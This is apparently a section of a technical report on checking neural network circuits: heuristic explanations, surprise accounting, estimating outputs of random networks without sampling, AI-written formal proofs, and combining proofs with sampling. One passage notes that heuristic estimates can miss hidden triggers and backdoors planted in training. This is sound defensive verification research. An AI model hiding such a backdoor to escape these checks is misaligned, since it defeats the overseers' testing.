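### Estimating without proof or samples

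The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, thinks that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Excluding those interactions requires proving that the network lacks a certain structure, which is often too difficult. For example, mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nobody has found a reason to doubt it.

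ARC proposes to assume by default that there is no structure beyond what has been identified, and to revise the estimate whenever someone points out more. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. For the network that picks the largest number, such an explanation approximated the error terms instead of assuming their worst-case values, and its accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

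ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits of surprise, counting both the coincidences the explanation relies on and those it leaves unexplained. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE has a probability of one half, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit, but an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other brings the total to 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. A tester could use such a score to compare two circuit hypotheses that pass the same sampled test.

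But a heuristic estimate has no δ. Its error depends on structure that nobody has noticed, such as a hidden trigger. ARC expects to have to build the explanation during training so that it accounts for anything training puts in the network, including backdoors.

In May 2026, ARC researchers showed that an estimate of this kind can beat sampling, at least for random networks (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). They studied plain layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs, plus further quantities that measure departures from a normal distribution, and calculates how each layer changes them. It does this without running any input through the network.

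For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ordinary ones. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions had 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling for the same computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

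The advantage was greatest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event. Importance sampling and splitting address the same problem, but here the method needs neither a proposal distribution nor a random walk.

The limitations are serious for circuits. Trained networks and input distributions known only through examples, such as ordinary text, remain open problems. The reported errors are also averages over many random networks, so they don't bound the error for any particular one. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that calculation can match any sampling method if it can also use information about how training produced the weights. If they are right, a tester would need a record of the network's training as well as the network.

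### Proofs written by AI

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. For *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code develop a proof that part of a compiler is correct. They gave advice in ordinary language but wrote none of the formal proof. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (2026) is closer to the subject of this report because it proves a result about what a whole class of networks can compute. A language model helped produce that proof, which is written in the proof-checking language Lean.

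Other projects use AI to write networks that are easy to check. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes small networks from a specification, and a certificate states for which inputs and in which arithmetic each one is exact. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) has a language model write and repair the weights of a network that chooses actions, using feedback from a probabilistic model checker. Like Somani's circuit, these networks are checkable because they were built to be, an advantage that networks trained on data lack.

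Gross and colleagues' proofs combine a general argument that holds for any network of the same design with a long calculation on one trained network's weights. They measure length by the calculation alone, because it is far longer than any reasonable argument. Using AI to write the argument quickly would not shorten the calculation. AI can shorten it only by finding structure that people missed. This is quite possible, since Gross and colleagues tried only 102 strategies and an AI could try many more. But if the errors cancel for no describable reason, no short proof exists.

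People also still have to check that the theorem is the right one. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), for which a coding agent wrote part of the proofs, leaves this check to the human reviewer. For a circuit, the reviewer has to check the same choices as in a sampled test, including the inputs, the interventions and the criterion for agreement.

The theorem may also describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that verifiers usually work on an exported copy of a network and often assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Their software defines a network once, in Lean, for both running and proving, and checks certificates from outside programs against that definition. Somani's proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Sampling avoids the problem because the tester runs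 the network itself.

### Proving part of the input space and sampling the rest

Proof and sampling can be combined. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argued that training is too random to expect a network to behave correctly on every input, so testers should estimate how probable failures are rather than reject a property because of one failing input. They suggested doing this by sampling, with symbolic analysis of the network to avoid redundant runs. The arithmetic is simple, although they gave no algorithm.

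Suppose a proof shows that the circuit never fails on a certain part of the input space. Then

failure rate = (probability of the unproved part) × (failure rate within it).

If the proof covers 99% of the probability, and 1,000 runs sampled from the remaining 1% all pass, then the failure rate within that 1% is at most 0.003 at 95% confidence. The overall failure rate is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.00003. Sampling without the proof would need about 100,000 runs, all passing, to give the same bound.

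| Share of probability proved | Bound after 1,000 clean runs on the rest | Clean runs needed without the proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 0.03% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 0.003% | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.0003% | 1,000,000 |

The tester doesn't need to know the proved share exactly. They can draw 100,000 inputs from D, count those in the proved part as clean without running them, and run the rest. About 1,000 inputs need running if the share is 99%, and about 2,000 if it is 98%, but the bound is 0.003% either way. This only requires a quick way to tell whether an input lies in the proved part.

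The proof and the sample must concern the same property. Hadad and colleagues' main experiments show that one logit stays within a tolerance, which doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the network choose the same class. They also ran a version that requires the right class to stay ahead of the runner-up. A tester who counts changed answers would need a proof more like that one. If Π varies, the proof must cover every value Π can insert.

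For circuits, this combination is still a proposal, and its value depends on how much of D a proof can cover. Existing verifiers can sometimes cover all of D if it consists of one image with small random changes, but almost none of it if it consists of new photographs. Between these extremes, a verifier that splits a region into cases may settle most of them before running out of time, and the tester could sample from the rest.

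When the inputs are sentences, a tester could run all of the most common ones. Suppose 10,000 sentences make up 90% of D, and the inserted values are fixed averages, so one run per sentence is conclusive. Running them all, followed by 1,000 clean runs on the remainder, gives a bound of 0.03%. Plain sampling gives the same bound after about 10,000 clean runs, so exhaustive checking saves no runs. It does give certainty about the 10,000 sentences, however often people use each one.

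The unproved part is also where failures are likely to be. A verifier succeeds most easily where the circuit and the network agree by a wide margin, so the inputs it can't settle tend to be those where the margin is small. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.002% and every failure lies in the unproved 1%. Then one in 500 runs drawn from that part fails, and the tester has only a 13.5% chance of seeing 1,000 runs without a failure, even though the circuit satisfies the 0.003% bound. A tester who expects this should plan a longer test that allows a few disagreements.
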